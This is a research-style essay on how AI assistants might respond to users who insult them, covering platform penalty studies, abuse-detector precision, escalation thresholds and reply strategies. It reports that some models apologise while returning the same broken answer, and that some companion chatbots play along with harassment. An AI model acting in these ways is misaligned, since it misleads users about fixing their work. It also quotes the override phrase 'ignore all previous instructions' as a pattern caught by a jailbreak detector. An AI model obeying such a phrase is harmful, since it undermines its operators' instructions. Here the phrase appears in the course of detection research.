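Yildirim and colleagues didn't find strong evidence that any version worked better than the others. The version that stressed the sender's legitimacy seemed to do best, with a reduction of perhaps 15–20%, and neither of the versions about what users could lose had an effect distinguishable from zero. They suggest that the warnings may have worked by making people notice their own language rather than by frightening them. None of the warnings made people more hateful. But the senders were strangers with small accounts,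 and the researchers point out that a warning from Twitter itself might provoke a different reaction. A warning from an assistant is closer to that untested case, since it comes from the product.

### Experiments with prompts

Twitter itself tested a gentler intervention, without threats. *Reconsidering Tweets* (Katsaros, Yang and Fratamico, 2021) describes a six-week experiment in early 2021 on 219,052 users who had written an offensive reply in English. A classifier checked each reply when the user tried to post it. Half the users then saw a prompt to review the reply, which they could edit, delete or send unchanged. The other half saw no prompt. All three researchers worked for Twitter at the time, and the company paid for the study.

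The prompted users sent 6.4% fewer offensive replies than the control group, an average of 5.80 each against 6.20. The total number of replies didn't fall, so the prompt apparently didn't drive people out of conversations. Users sent 69% of the prompted replies unchanged, cancelled 9% and revised 22%. In a sample of 100 revised replies, 37 were less offensive than the original, 18 had merely gained asterisks or a similar disguise, and 3 were more offensive.

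The effect lasted beyond the prompt itself, at least within the six weeks. Compared with the control group, 4.3% fewer prompted users wrote a second offensive reply and 12.9% fewer wrote a fifth. But users cancelled about 11% of replies the first time they saw the prompt and fewer each time after that, so Katsaros and colleagues recommend changing its wording or design from time to time. This is a reason for an assistant not to repeat the same objection after every insult.

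Figures from YouTube and Xbox can't show how much their penalties reduced repeat offences, because neither company compared its offenders with similar people it had left alone. YouTube reports that 94% of users who receive a first strike never get a second, and says this shows the system works. Xbox says that only a third of the players it suspended in 2022 were suspended again. But most people who offend once don't soon offend again, even if the platform does nothing. In the Twitter experiment, about 62% of users who saw no prompt didn't write a second offensive reply during the six weeks, compared with about 64% of prompted users.

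### Research on explanations

Reddit's volunteer moderators explain only some of their post removals. In a 2019 study of about 32 million Reddit posts, Jhaver, Bruckman and Gilbert found that users who received an explanation were less likely to have later posts removed. Katsaros and colleagues cite a study by Tyler and others with a similar result for people who received education about the rules in the week after a removal. *Throwaway Accounts and Moderation on Reddit* (2025) adds that such openness might make moderation seem fairer, although it didn't test this. The 2019 study was not a randomised trial, and moderators may explain more often to users who look willing to learn, which would make explanations seem more effective than they are.

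A newer and larger study, *Who, Why, and How* (Zhou, Young and colleagues, 2026), examined 11.8 million moderation events on Reddit between 2021 and 2025. It counted users as compliant if they kept posting after a removal and didn't keep having posts removed. Compliance was highest when a bot explained the removal, and users were most likely to stop posting when the explanation came from an anonymous team account. If this holds for assistants, an automatic message isn't at a disadvantage merely because no human wrote it. But moderators choose which removals to leave to bots, probably the more routine ones, so easier cases may partly explain the higher compliance.

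Zhou and colleagues also found that longer explanations and messages that addressed the user personally were associated with less resistance after routine violations but could backfire after serious ones. These findings are only suggestive, since just 33 of the 480 combinations of wording and circumstances they tested survived a correction for chance findings. Still, they count against the idea that a worse insult calls for a longer explanation.

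These studies cover warnings, prompts and removals, which take little or nothing away from the user. None of them isolates the effect of a suspension on the person suspended, so a designer who wants to end conversations or restrict accounts can't cite them as evidence that doing so improves behaviour.

### How far the comparison holds

Platform penalties mostly protect other users. The journalist with a bullseye over her face couldn't wait for Meta to count to ten, and the Oversight Board criticised the company for acting too slowly. An insult in a private chat with an assistant puts no person at risk while the gentler steps are tried. Unless one gives a lot of weight to possible harm to the model, the case for skipping steps largely disappears. (A user who threatens a real person while talking to an assistant raises a question about dangerous content, and the ladder for insults isn't the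 right tool for it.)

The lack of an audience may also change how well a response works. In the experiment by Yildirim and colleagues, the warning was public and mentioned a suspended user whom the recipient had followed. A programmer alone with a chatbot has no reputation to protect and no suspended friend to think of. The prompt that Katsaros and colleagues tested is a closer match, because it was private and was meant to catch people in a heated moment, like a programmer whose code has just crashed again. But those people were about to insult another human being, and some may have stopped because the prompt reminded them of this.

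Xbox can suspend an abusive player's chat and still let them play games. An AI assistant can't separate the two this way because a programmer, for example, types insults and error messages into the same box. Ending the conversation would stop both the abuse and the work. The nearest equivalent to an Xbox chat suspension is for the assistant to keep fixing the code while declining to discuss the insults. For assistants, the principle behind the Xbox rule therefore supports setting a boundary and continuing to help rather than ending the conversation.

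An assistant also usually decides how to respond to abuse aimed at itself. On Xbox, a player who is insulted can report it but doesn't decide the penalty. A council officer on an abusive call is closer to the assistant's position, but the council leaves lasting restrictions to someone more senior. A company could divide the work in the same way, letting the model object and warn while a person or a separate process decides about the account. The Board's point about appeals applies here too, since having the same model review the same transcript again is unlikely to catch its mistake.

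Strike systems also need a record of past offences. YouTube counts offences over 90 days, Xbox over six months and Facebook over a year, but a model often has access to only the current conversation, so it can't tell a first outburst from a daily habit. A user can then start with a clean record by opening a new chat. YouTube limits this kind of evasion by forbidding restricted users to switch to another channel, and it can terminate all their channels if they do. To copy this rule, an AI company would have to record insults across people's private conversations, which is a lot of surveillance for a small harm.

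For most products, it makes more sense to fit the whole ladder inside one conversation. The warning then has to come in the same conversation as the penalty, because a model that can't see earlier conversations can't rely on a warning it gave there. Expiry still makes sense within a single conversation. If the programmer stops the insults and works civilly for an hour, a new outburst should get the same response as a first one.

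The threat to close a chat is weak because users can easily start another, but this may matter less than it seems. On Twitter, warnings that stressed the consequences of suspension worked no better than the others. If warnings work mainly by making people notice what they have written, a plain objection could achieve much of the same effect without any threat. The differences between the Twitter messages were too small to show whether this is true.

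## Recognising abuse and weighing the cost of mistakes

If every step of escalation happens within one conversation, a company doesn't need long records of its users' insults, but the model or a separate program that scans messages still has to recognise insults as they arrive. Either will sometimes be wrong, and the harm depends on the response. A user who gets a mistaken objection is irritated for a moment, but can lose an afternoon's work if the conversation is closed by mistake.

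Much of the early work on detecting abuse used tweets and online comments, in which people attack other people. In 2021 Amanda Cercas Curry, Gavin Abercrombie and Verena Rieser released ConvAbuse, a set of English conversations with three older systems: a social chatbot, a rule-based one and a task-specific one. Several experts labelled the messages, because people often disagree about whether a remark is abusive. The abuse was more sexual than in the usual datasets, so a detector trained on tweets and comments would have learned from the wrong examples. But people didn't spend hours working with these systems, so ConvAbuse can't show how often programmers abuse an assistant over a broken function.

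### Two detectors on the same messages

Zeng and colleagues searched 777,453 English conversations with 25 models for a list of word patterns based partly on the ConvAbuse categories. The conversations, which contain about 1.5 million user messages, took place between April and August 2023 on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare models, and on a demonstration page for the Vicuna model. Each message also had labels from OpenAI's moderation classifier, which scores text for harassment, hate, sexual content and violence.

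The word patterns flagged 31,755 messages, and the classifier flagged 16,484 for harassment or hate. Only 3,240 messages appeared in both groups. The two detectors gave the same verdict on 97.2% of messages, which sounds impressive until one remembers that nearly every message is harmless. Two detectors that flagged messages at random, at these rates, would agree on 96.8%. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for this:

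κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.9721 − 0.9683) / (1 − 0.9683) ≈ 0.12

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance, so 0.12 is very low. The detectors disagree mainly because they respond to different things. The classifier flags toxic content, whoever the target is. When Zeng and colleagues checked 223 messages that only the classifier had flagged, just 8.1% were aimed at the assistant. Most of the others were requests for toxic content, such as a racist story. The word patterns catch orders such as "ignore all previous instructions", which contain nothing toxic.

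The researchers also checked a sample of flags from each group of word patterns, to see how many were genuine:

| What the patterns look for | Share of user messages flagged | Genuine flags in the sample |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 0.43% | 61 of 74 (82%) |
| Pressure for sexual content | 0.45% | 57 of 78 (73%) |
| Threats | 0.023% | 36 of 73 (49%) |
| False claims of authority | 0.002% | 9 of 23 (39%) |
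| Insults | 0.086% | 21 of 70 (30%) |
| Aggressive demands | 0.45% | 13 of 79 (16%) |
| Swearing | 0.79% | 9 of 78 (12%) |
| Hatred of a group | 0.010% | 1 of 76 (1%) |

The patterns worked best on jailbreaks, which tend to follow a formula. They did much worse on insults, swearing and hate, which matter more here. Some of the reasons are obvious from the published patterns. "Idiot" and "waste of time" count as insults wherever they occur, so asking whether a course is a waste of time would be classed as an insult. "I'll report back to you" also matches a pattern for threats.

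A current model that sees the whole conversation should avoid mistakes like these. Zeng and colleagues used a current model, Claude Opus 4.8, to decide which flags were genuine, but it saw each message on its own. It had to classify lines like "You're useless" without knowing what came before or after. One of the researchers then relabelled 107 of the items without seeing the model's answers. They agreed on most individual messages, but of 55 messages flagged for swearing, the researcher counted 9 as genuine abuse and the model counted 6. Some of the uncertainty in any detector's score therefore comes from uncertainty about what should count as abuse.

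### How common abuse is

Zeng and colleagues estimated the actual amount of mistreatment by multiplying the number of flags in each group by the group's precision, the share of flagged cases that were genuine. Precision was about 39.5% for flags from word patterns alone, 35.0% for flags from both detectors and 8.1% for flags from the classifier alone. This gave an estimate of roughly 13,500 messages, or 0.90% of the total.

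Most of those messages are not abuse in the sense used here. After the same correction, jailbreaks make up 0.35% of all user messages, pressure for sexual content 0.32%, and swearing, insults, threats and hate together about 0.13%, or one message in 800. Genuine cases that only the classifier flagged could raise that last share to about 0.2%.

These figures leave out whatever both detectors missed. One of the researchers reviewed 29 messages that neither detector had flagged and found mistreatment in four, all involving role-play or pressure for content rather than plain insults. The sample is tiny and came from one part of the data, but if the same share held throughout, the missed cases would far outnumber the ones found. The true rate could therefore be higher than 0.90%.

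A company also cannot assume that its own product has the same rate. The share of conversations in which the classifier flagged a user for harassment ranged from 0.54% for an early Claude model to 7.21% for a small open model, FastChat-T5. Much of this variation was already present in the first message, before the model had answered, so it seems to depend more on who used each model and what they came to try than on how the model behaved.

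In a more recent study of everyday use, the analytics company Searchable examined 8 million messages that people had voluntarily shared from conversations with ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude between September 2025 and September 2026, according to 24 Канал's *Огромное количество людей оскорбляет ИИ* (2026). NEWStalk 870's *Are you mean to your AI chatbot?* (2026) reports that one in three American users had sworn at or insulted a chatbot during the year, and that 19.1 of every 10,000 words they sent were derogatory.

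The figures of a third of users and one message in 800 are compatible, though the first sounds far worse. If every message had a 0.13% chance of being abusive, someone who sent 300 messages in a year would have about a one-in-three chance of sending at least one abusive message. Abuse is probably concentrated among fewer people, but the calculation shows that a third of users can be abusive at least once in a population that is polite almost all the time.

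Searchable's figure may also include a lot of swearing that expresses frustration rather than abuse. Its main measure is the number of swear words and slurs per 10,000 words, which doesn't distinguish "this damn spreadsheet" from "you damn idiot". People who volunteer their chats may also differ from those who don't.

Survey results depend heavily on whether users are asked about swearing or insults. In a survey covered by TechRadar's *I almost always say thanks to ChatGPT*, nearly 70% of users admitted to swearing at chatbots out of frustration. But only 6% of the 1,005 people surveyed by Bitkom, a German industry association, said they had insulted their AI bot, according to heise online's *Men insult AI bots*. The surveys covered different people, but a gap would also be expected if many people swear while using a chatbot and few insult it.

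The Searchable study is more useful on what provokes users. *近三分之一美國用戶罵 AI 機器人 Anthropic 新規遏止惡意行為* (葉, 2026) reports that about 52% of the hostile messages came after the chatbot had ignored instructions, given a wrong or invented answer, or misunderstood the request, and another 8% came after a refusal or a lecture. So in at least half of these cases the user probably still had a task to finish, like the programmer with the broken function. The 8% also suggests that if an assistant lectures someone it has wrongly taken for an abuser, it may provoke the kind of insults it was objecting to.

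Complaints with swearing also ended worse. 24 Канал quotes Searchable's staff as saying that chatbots resolved 31% of them by the end of the conversation and left 35% unfixed, compared with 41% and 24% for calm corrections. (葉 gives 24% and 35% as the shares resolved, apparently mistaking the unfixed shares for the resolved ones.) This doesn't show that swearing makes the help worse, because harder problems take more attempts and people swear more when the third attempt fails.

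### Why jailbreaks come first and insults later

Zeng and colleagues tracked the flags through the first twelve user messages of a conversation. Jailbreaks and other forms of pressure appeared in 1.14% of first messages, fell to 0.53% of second messages and rose to only 0.74% by the twelfth. Swearing, insults, threats and hate appeared in 0.84% of first messages, fell at the second message and then rose to 1.25%.

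A jailbreak attempt needs no provocation. The user arrives with a prepared text, often copied from elsewhere, and tries it straight away. The 6,403 jailbreak flags came from only 2,199 different texts, and one template accounted for 191 of them. An insult usually has a cause, such as a second failed fix, which takes a few messages to develop.

Polite people leaving early and angrier people staying can't explain the rise in insults. When Zeng and colleagues followed only conversations with at least twelve user messages, flags for swearing, insults, threats and hate still rose from 0.53% at the second message to 1.25% at the twelfth.

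They don't fully deal with one weakness. These flags are raw, and most come from the swearing patterns, where only about one in nine was genuine. Long sessions may just contain more fiction with foul-mouthed characters. Growing frustration is still the likelier explanation, since so many hostile messages follow a failed answer.

### What fools a detector

A detector can stumble over the forum moderator's quotation, the translator's Spanish insult and the programmer's swearing at the crash. Other cases are less obvious:

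- **Role-play.** A novelist asks the assistant to play a timid clerk, then shouts at the clerk for twenty messages. No quotation marks separate the character from the user. When both of the detectors that Zeng and colleagues compared flagged a message, most of the false positives were role-play and erotica full of swearing.
- **Sorting.** A user asks the assistant to label a thousand comments as rude or polite. Requests to sort text also set off the patterns for aggressive demands, because they often end with "yes or no".
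- **Pasted text.** A chapter, an email thread or an error log can contain almost anything. Zeng and colleagues ignored most matches in the middle of messages longer than 800 characters, which removed between a fifth and a quarter of the flags for swearing, insults, threats and sexual pressure. The drawback is that a genuine insult in the middle of a long message also escapes.
- **Involuntary speech.** Some people with Tourette syndrome have vocal tics that include obscenities or insults, and a voice assistant transcribes them like any other words.
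- **Distress.** Someone in a panic, or confused by dementia, may tell the assistant to shut up and call it useless.

Waiting for repetition before acting avoids penalising a programmer who swears once, but it doesn't protect a user with a tic, which will recur whatever the assistant says. Stress can make tics worse, so a warning may increase them. When a distressed user insults the assistant, a detector can correctly identify the insult, but closing the thread can still be the wrong response because it leaves a person in trouble with nobody to talk to.

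Detectors that match insult patterns miss abuse that avoids the usual words, such as "You have the reasoning skills of a doorknob." A model that understands the sentence would catch it. It could also ask a novelist whether the shouting in a message is part of the story. Errors can also differ by language and dialect.

### Why a good detector can be wrong half the time

Suppose that 900 of 100,000 conversations are abusive, and a detector catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging only 1% of the other 99,100. It produces 810 correct flags and 991 wrong ones. Most of its flags are therefore wrong, and its precision is 810 out of 1,801, or 45%.

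In general, if p is the share of conversations that are abusive, r the share of those that the detector catches and f the share of innocent conversations that it wrongly flags, then:

precision = p × r / (p × r + (1 − p) × f)

Because innocent conversations are so much more common, the false-flag rate f affects precision far more than the detection rate r. Catching 99% of the abuse instead of 90% would raise precision only from 45% to 47%, while cutting false flags from 1% to 0.1% would raise it to 89%. Precision also depends heavily on how rare abuse is. With 200 abusive conversations instead of 900, the original detector's precision would be 15%.

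An obvious remedy is to require a second flag, for example on a later message, before doing anything drastic. How well that works depends on whether the detector repeats its mistakes:

| | Abusive conversations | Innocent conversations | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| One flag | 810 | 991 | 45% |
| Two flags, independent errors | 729 | 10 | 99% |
| Two flags, half of the false flags recur | 729 | 496 | 60% |

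A detector's errors usually have a lasting cause, so they are not independent. If it mistakes the novelist's first scene for abuse, it will probably make the same mistake in the second. Data from Zeng and colleagues fit this pattern. After they accounted for several other factors, the odds that the word patterns would flag a message were about 27 times as high if they had also flagged the user's previous message. Some of that increase reflects real anger carrying over, but with precision this low, much of it may be the same mistake repeated.

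Using a different detector for the second flag doesn't guarantee independence either. The classifier and the word patterns both reacted to the same obscene fiction. When both flagged a message, 35% of the flags were genuine, about four times the precision of the classifier alone but no better than the 39.5% for the word patterns alone. The comparison with the word patterns is rough because the researchers used different criteria for the two checks.

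The second flag should therefore add new information, which the assistant can get by objecting and seeing how the user responds. The novelist will explain that the clerk is a character, and the programmer may apologise or send another insult. A flag after that exchange is much stronger evidence than a second flag on the same kind of text.

Every extra flag also lets some abuse through. One flag misses 90 of the 900 abusive conversations, and two flags miss 171.

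### How sure to be before acting

The probability that would justify a response depends on what it achieves when the user is abusive and what it costs when they aren't. Let p now be the probability that this particular user is being abusive, B the benefit of acting rightly and C the cost of acting wrongly, both compared with carrying on. On average, acting gains p × B and loses (1 − p) × C. It is worthwhile when the gain is larger:

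p × B > (1 − p) × C, which rearranges to p > C / (B + C)

Only the ratio of B to C matters, so a designer can choose any units. If the AI objects while supplying the corrected function, the objection might do some good if the user is abusive and would hardly bother a user who isn't, so let B be 4 and C be 1. The threshold is then 1/5, or 20%. Ending the conversation would make an innocent user lose the thread and the work in it, so suppose B is 1 and C is 19. The threshold is then 19/20, or 95%.

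The numbers in the example above are invented, but they show how the same flag can justify one step and not another. A single flag means a 45% chance of abuse, which is high enough for the objection but far too low for closing the thread. Two flags justify closing it only if the errors are independent. If each new check flags half of the remaining false positives again and catches 90% of the remaining abuse, it takes seven flags to pass 95%. By then the detector has missed more than half of the abusive conversations.

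The word patterns are no better. Based on their precision, a flag for threats (49%) or insults (30%) would justify an objection, but a flag for swearing (12%) would not, and none of the three would justify ending the conversation.

The p in the formula has to be a real probability, and a detector's score may not be one. A detector can give messages a score of 0.95 without being right about 95% of them. To check, the developer has to collect messages with that score and count how many are actually abusive. That proportion may change when the product or its users change.

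The formula also compares a step only with doing nothing, so passing the threshold doesn't make a step proportionate. Suppose the assistant is 99% sure that the user is abusive. With the numbers above, objecting has an expected value of 0.99 × 4 − 0.01 × 1 = 3.95, and ending the conversation has an expected value of 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 19 = 0.80. Both are better than doing nothing, but objecting is much better than ending the conversation. Comparing the steps with each other is a form of the necessity question from the proportionality test. If the assistant has already objected several times without effect, the benefit of objecting again falls towards zero, and ending the conversation may become the better choice.

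B should also be a net benefit. A person who really is abusive still loses something when the thread closes, such as a half-repaired function, and the designer should subtract that loss. If nothing is left, closing the thread isn't justified even when the abuse is certain.

### Who pays for each mistake

A false positive harms the user, and the harm grows with each step of escalation. Moderators, translators, crime writers and people with vocal tics will set off a detector repeatedly, while most other users never notice it. Even random errors add up for people who use an assistant often. If a detector wrongly flags 1% of innocent conversations, someone who has 300 of them in a year can expect three false flags and has about a 95% chance of at least one. A strike system that simply added up flags would therefore penalise people for using the assistant often.

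Who is harmed by missed abuse depends on what the response was meant to do. In a private coding chat, it may harm nobody, or it may harm the model if the model has interests. If the aim was to discourage a habit, it harms the people the user talks to later, to the extent that the habit carries over. In customer support, it can harm the employee who takes over the chat without knowing how the customer has behaved. Missing a threat there is much more serious than missing an insult to a bot, so it makes sense to accept more false positives when the only consequence is a note to the employee.

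The company may hardly notice either kind of mistake. Some wrongly flagged users complain, but others just leave, and missed abuse produces no flag to review. To find it, someone has to read a sample of conversations that the detector passed, as Zeng and colleagues did with their 29 messages. If one message in 800 is abusive, a random sample would need thousands of messages to find more than a few cases, and people would have to read many private conversations that contain nothing wrong.

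## Choosing whether to ignore, redirect, object or warn

Ignoring abuse, redirecting, objecting and warning all burden the user little as long as the help continues, so a designer needs another basis for choosing among them. Researchers compared replies to abuse before today's assistants existed, and their findings depend a good deal on what they measured.

### Three older experiments

Cercas Curry and Rieser studied how onlookers judge different replies to abuse. They condensed the abuse in 600,000 customer conversations into 109 typical remarks, all sexual harassment, and tried these on commercial voice assistants and a range of chatbots. This produced 2,441 replies, and 472 crowd workers rated whether such replies were "acceptable behaviour in a work environment". Polite refusals scored highest, averaging 0.480 on a scale from 0 to 1. Giving no answer came second with 0.445, telling the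 user off scored 0.423, and insulting the user back came last with 0.341. The averages are close together, and ratings varied by age. Raters aged 45 and over gave jokes 0.308, while each younger group gave them more than 0.42.

Chin, Molefi and Yi (2020), in *Empathy Is All You Need*, tested how a voice agent's reply to abuse affects the abuser's feelings. They assigned each of 98 participants one kind of abuse (insults, threats or swearing) to use on three agents in turn: one that avoided the subject, one that showed empathy and one that retaliated. Participants felt less angry and more guilty with the empathic agent than with the other two. Earlier research links less anger and more guilt to less aggression, but the experiment didn't measure whether anyone became less abusive, and people told to abuse an agent may not feel what real abusers feel.

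In *Large-Scale Quantitative Evaluation of Dialogue Agents' Response Strategies against Offensive Users*, Li, Soylu and Manning (2021) measured what real users did after a chatbot replied to their offensive remarks. They ran the chatbot in the summer of 2020 in the Alexa Prize, an Amazon competition in which university teams' bots chat with people who own Alexa devices. When a user said something offensive, the bot picked one type of reply and kept to it for the rest of the conversation. The team collected 13,276 offensive conversations, and more than half of the offensive remarks were sexual.

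| Type of reply | Conversations | Users who offended again | Average turns until they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid: "I'd rather not talk about that." | 1,724 | 91.8% | 1.0 |
| Ask: "Why did you say that?" | 1,755 | 95.2% | 1.1 |
| Avoid, then offer a new topic | 1,759 | 46.6% | 7.3 |
| Object, then offer a new topic | 1,859 | 47.1% | 6.8 |
| Sympathise, then offer a new topic | 1,814 | 43.2% | 6.7 |
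| Avoid, use the user's name, then offer a new topic | 860 | 40.6% | 8.6 |

Offering a new topic, such as the user's favourite musician, roughly halved the share of users who offended again. What the bot said before changing the subject mattered far less. Objecting did no better or worse than politely avoiding the remark. Sympathy did slightly better, as Chin and colleagues would have predicted, but the difference was not statistically significant after the usual correction for testing many pairs. Using the user's name may also have helped a little, but the bot could do this only with users who had given it, and they may have been friendlier from the start.

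The 92% re-offense rate for plain avoidance probably makes that reply look worse than it is. A person who hears only "I'd rather not talk about that" has nothing to respond to except the refusal. Most of the few users who didn't offend again left about one turn later.

### Why the best-rated reply may not work best

Cercas Curry and Rieser found that people rate polite refusals, such as "I'd rather not talk about that," most highly. But in the Alexa experiment, nine in ten users carried on after getting that reply.

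One reason for the gap is that raters watch a conversation they have no part in. *Can chatbots be allies against prejudice and general incivility?*, a conference presentation, reports three experiments on chatbots that confront customers about uncivil remarks. Customers who were confronted found it less appropriate from a chatbot than from a human, because they believed that chatbots have no moral agency. Customers who only observed the confrontation saw no difference. Raters could therefore approve an objection that irritates the person it is meant for.

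The ratings also depend on what raters are asked. Asking what would be acceptable at work favours restrained replies, but a reply can be acceptable without stopping the abuse. Raters scored insulting the user back lowest, yet Steve Worswick reported that Mitsuku's abusers became friendlier once the bot did it. Hardly any company would want its assistant to insult users, even if it worked, so ratings are still useful for ruling replies out.

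Counting repeat offences can also be misleading. In the Alexa experiment, a user who hung up straight after the bot's reply counted as having stopped offending. That hardly matters for a bot that people talk to for fun, but a coding assistant has failed if a programmer gives up and leaves with a broken function. For an assistant that helps with tasks, designers should measure both whether the abuse stopped and whether the user got what they came for.

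Nobody seems to have repeated the Alexa experiment with a current general-purpose assistant. The newer studies test parts of the question, such as how people react to apologies, sympathy or criticism from a chatbot.

### Carrying on

In the coding case, carrying on means a reply like "The crash comes from rows where the date is blank. This version skips them", followed by the code. The best reason to try this first is that the assistant can often remove the cause of the user's anger, since about half of the hostile messages in Searchable's data came after a failed answer.

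Continuing to help can also show the assistant why the user is insulting it. If the insults continue once the function works, the broken code can't be the whole explanation, which the assistant could not have known from the first insult.

The drawback is that the user gets no sign that anything was wrong. Li and colleagues worried about this even with their more successful replies, because they shared the concern raised in the UNESCO report about what users learn when abuse of a female voice goes unanswered.

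Ignoring an insult is different from joining in. *Illusions of Intimacy* (2025) examined conversations with companion chatbots, which people use for friendship or romance. The chatbots played along about 45% of the time after spikes of harassment from users, and roughly 60–70% of the time after sexual or violent spikes. A coding assistant that answers "Guilty as charged, I'm garbage!" is also playing along. The reply may get a laugh, but it turns the insult into a game, and the user may well insult the assistant again.

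### What to say about the assistant's own mistake

When the assistant is the one that broke the function, it has to decide how to handle its mistake as well as whether to mention the insult. It can fix the function without comment, explain what went wrong, apologise or respond to the user's feelings.

Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues (2025), in *Who's Sorry Now*, compared three kinds of apology. A rote apology is just "sorry", an explanatory one includes how the mistake happened, and an empathic one focuses on the harm and regret. The researchers showed 162 people conversations in which a chatbot gave a fictional user gender-biased career advice, invented a citation or got a reservation time wrong. People generally preferred the explanatory apology, but they favoured the empathic one after the biased advice and showed no clear preference after the invented citation.

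An explanatory apology for the function might be "Sorry, I assumed every row had a date." This is more useful than a bare "sorry" because the programmer can check whether the diagnosis is right. But every apology in the experiment came with the same successful correction, so the results can't show how much an apology helps without one. The participants were also judging how a chatbot treated someone else, a weakness the experiment shares with crowd ratings.

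Models often apologise without changing their answer. Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, challenged the answers of 14 models and collected 32,340 replies. The challenges ranged from mild doubt to "That's completely false", but contained no personal insults. The models apologised in 33% of the replies, and in 59% of those they kept their original claim. Sometimes this is right, because users also challenge correct answers. But when a function still crashes, apologising and returning the same broken code is wrong and gives the user a fresh reason to be angry.

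Whether to mention the user's feelings is harder to settle, because two recent studies contradict each other. *USF study reveals chatbots with empathy can worsen customer reactions* (University of South Florida, 2026) describes three experiments in which service chatbots acknowledged and mirrored customers' negative emotions. Customers often resented this, judged the chatbot less competent and were less satisfied. Dezhi Yin, one of the researchers, said that empathy from a chatbot "can feel intrusive".

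In *No Hard Feelings* (2026), Efthymiou, Mari and colleagues found the opposite. They had 394 people ask a bank's voice assistant about a missing $500 transfer. For some of them, the assistant repeatedly misunderstood what they said before solving the problem. In this group, people who spoke to an empathic version reported less verbal aggression than those who spoke to a merely polite one (3.79 against 4.22) and more satisfaction (4.34 against 3.36). When nothing went wrong, the two versions did about equally well.

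It isn't clear why the results differ. *No Hard Feelings* has four authors, one of whom works for Hume AI. The experiment used that company's voice product, which also supplied the readings of anger in people's voices. This calls for some caution, though the satisfaction scores came from ordinary questionnaires. The assistant also solved the problem for everybody in the end, so the study shows at most that sympathy helps people wait for a fix, not that it can replace one.

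A designer's own taste is a poor guide to how an assistant should reply to an upset user. Zubicueta Portales and Fjeld asked people to write an assistant's replies to angry, sad or frightened users. Most of the men preferred a neutral tone and moved the task forward, while most of the women used a wider range of replies, with more open empathy and reassurance. Until the evidence is clearer, it seems safest for the assistant to acknowledge its mistake without commenting on the user's feelings. It can say "I misread how the sheet stores blank dates" because it can know that. If it says "I can tell how frustrated you are", it is guessing, and the user may not want to hear it.

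### Whether apologies provoke hostility

A result from Zeng and colleagues seems to count against apologising at all. They looked at 721,020 pairs of an assistant's reply and the user's next message. The next message was hostile after 3.16% of replies that contained an apology, but after only 1.66% of the others. (They counted a message as hostile if it matched their word patterns, so the figures include jailbreaks and many false positives.)

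They express the difference as an odds ratio. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, so the ratio here is:

(0.0316 / 0.9684) / (0.0166 / 0.9834) ≈ 1.93

The researchers report 1.94 from the unrounded figures. The ratio fell to 1.56 once they accounted for refusals, hedging, reply length and how far the conversation had gone, and to 1.25 once they also accounted for whether the user's previous message was hostile. When they used OpenAI's moderation classifier instead of the word patterns, that last adjustment lowered the ratio from 2.19 to 1.64.

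We would expect the final drop if angry users receive more apologies. Users who have just complained are more likely than others to complain again, and assistants are more likely to apologise to them. Much of the apparent effect of the apology would then be due to anger the users already felt.

What remains still doesn't show that apologies cause hostility. The researchers could control only for anger that a detector had flagged, and "that's the third time it has crashed" would pass as calm. They also couldn't measure directly whether the answer was any good. An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose that users turn hostile after 4% of failed answers and 1% of good ones, and that an apology makes no difference to them at all. If 70% of the replies with an apology are failed answers, and 20% of the other replies are, then:

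- after an apology, 0.7 × 4% + 0.3 × 1% = 3.1% of the next messages are hostile
- after any other reply, 0.2 × 4% + 0.8 × 1% = 1.6% are

These are almost exactly the percentages in the real data, and in the example the apologies are harmless.

The association appeared in 20 of the 23 models with enough data, and it persisted when the researchers left out replies that refused a request. One of their word patterns counts "stop apologizing" as an aggressive demand, which would link apologies to hostility by definition, but the association also held when they dropped demands from the count. The researchers make no causal claim. Establishing a cause would take an experiment that adds or removes apologies at random.

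They checked the content of 53 genuine apologies and found that 30 (57%) came with a refusal or no real answer. They advise treating such an apology as a sign that the answer needs improving, and not apologising again. This is sensible whatever the cause, because the user wanted a better answer.

Comparing whole models gives the opposite pattern. Across 24 models, those that apologised more tended to receive less hostility after their replies (a correlation of −0.47). Both patterns can hold at once. Suppose a well-trained model apologises in 20% of its replies, and users turn hostile after 2% of its apologies and 1% of its other replies. A cruder model apologises in 5% of its replies, and users turn hostile after 4% of its apologies and 2% of its other replies. For both models, hostility is twice as common after an apology. But users turn hostile after 1.2% of all the well-trained model's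 replies and 2.1% of the cruder model's, because the well-trained model gives them less cause for anger.

Zeng and colleagues suggest that better-trained models apologise politely, frustrate people less and attract calmer users. Their data give little support to the last claim. If these models attracted calmer users, the first messages they received should have been less hostile, but how often a model apologised had almost no relation to hostility in the first message (a correlation of 0.05). This evidence is suggestive at best, because it covers only 24 models, all from 2023. Still, it does mean that a company can't reduce abuse just by training its assistant to apologise more often.

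### Redirecting

A redirection might read "Let's get back to the spreadsheet. Which rows still fail?" The assistant doesn't need it while each insult comes with a new error message, because the user is still on the subject. It becomes useful when the user sends only insults or starts asking whether the assistant can think.

The Alexa experiment is the best evidence for redirecting abusive users. A coding assistant has an advantage over the Alexa bot because its user already cares about the error message, whereas few people who have just made an obscene remark want to discuss musicians. But the Alexa users had come to chat and could easily take up a new topic, while a programmer whose code has failed three times may be harder to distract.

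A question meant to redirect an abusive user should be about the work. For example, "Which rows still fail?" gives the user something to do. Asking "Why did you say that?" invites the user to repeat the remark, as 95% of the Alexa users who heard that question did.

Users may leave a conversation even when an assistant stays calm and steers them back to the topic. *Taming Toxic Talk* (2026) describes chatbots that invited people who had posted toxic comments to reflect on them. Participants trolled the chatbot or were hostile to it in 21% of the conversations. The chatbots mostly stayed calm and kept encouraging reflection, which sometimes worked, but many participants gave up and left. Hostility fell from 29% of conversations in the first wave to 11% in the second, which tried a more conversational style, among other changes. The waves may have differed in other ways too, but the result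 suggests that an assistant's manner before anyone gets angry may matter more than its reply to an insult.

Redirecting goes wrong when the insult contains a real complaint. If the user writes "You idiot, you renamed my columns again" and the assistant steers back to the blank dates, it has ignored the complaint. The user will probably repeat it, and the assistant should then fix the column names. If the user ignores the question and sends another insult with no complaint in it, asking again is unlikely to help, and the assistant should object.

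### Objecting

An objection can be one short sentence before the answer, as in "Please don't call me names. The crash comes from the blank dates, and this version skips them."

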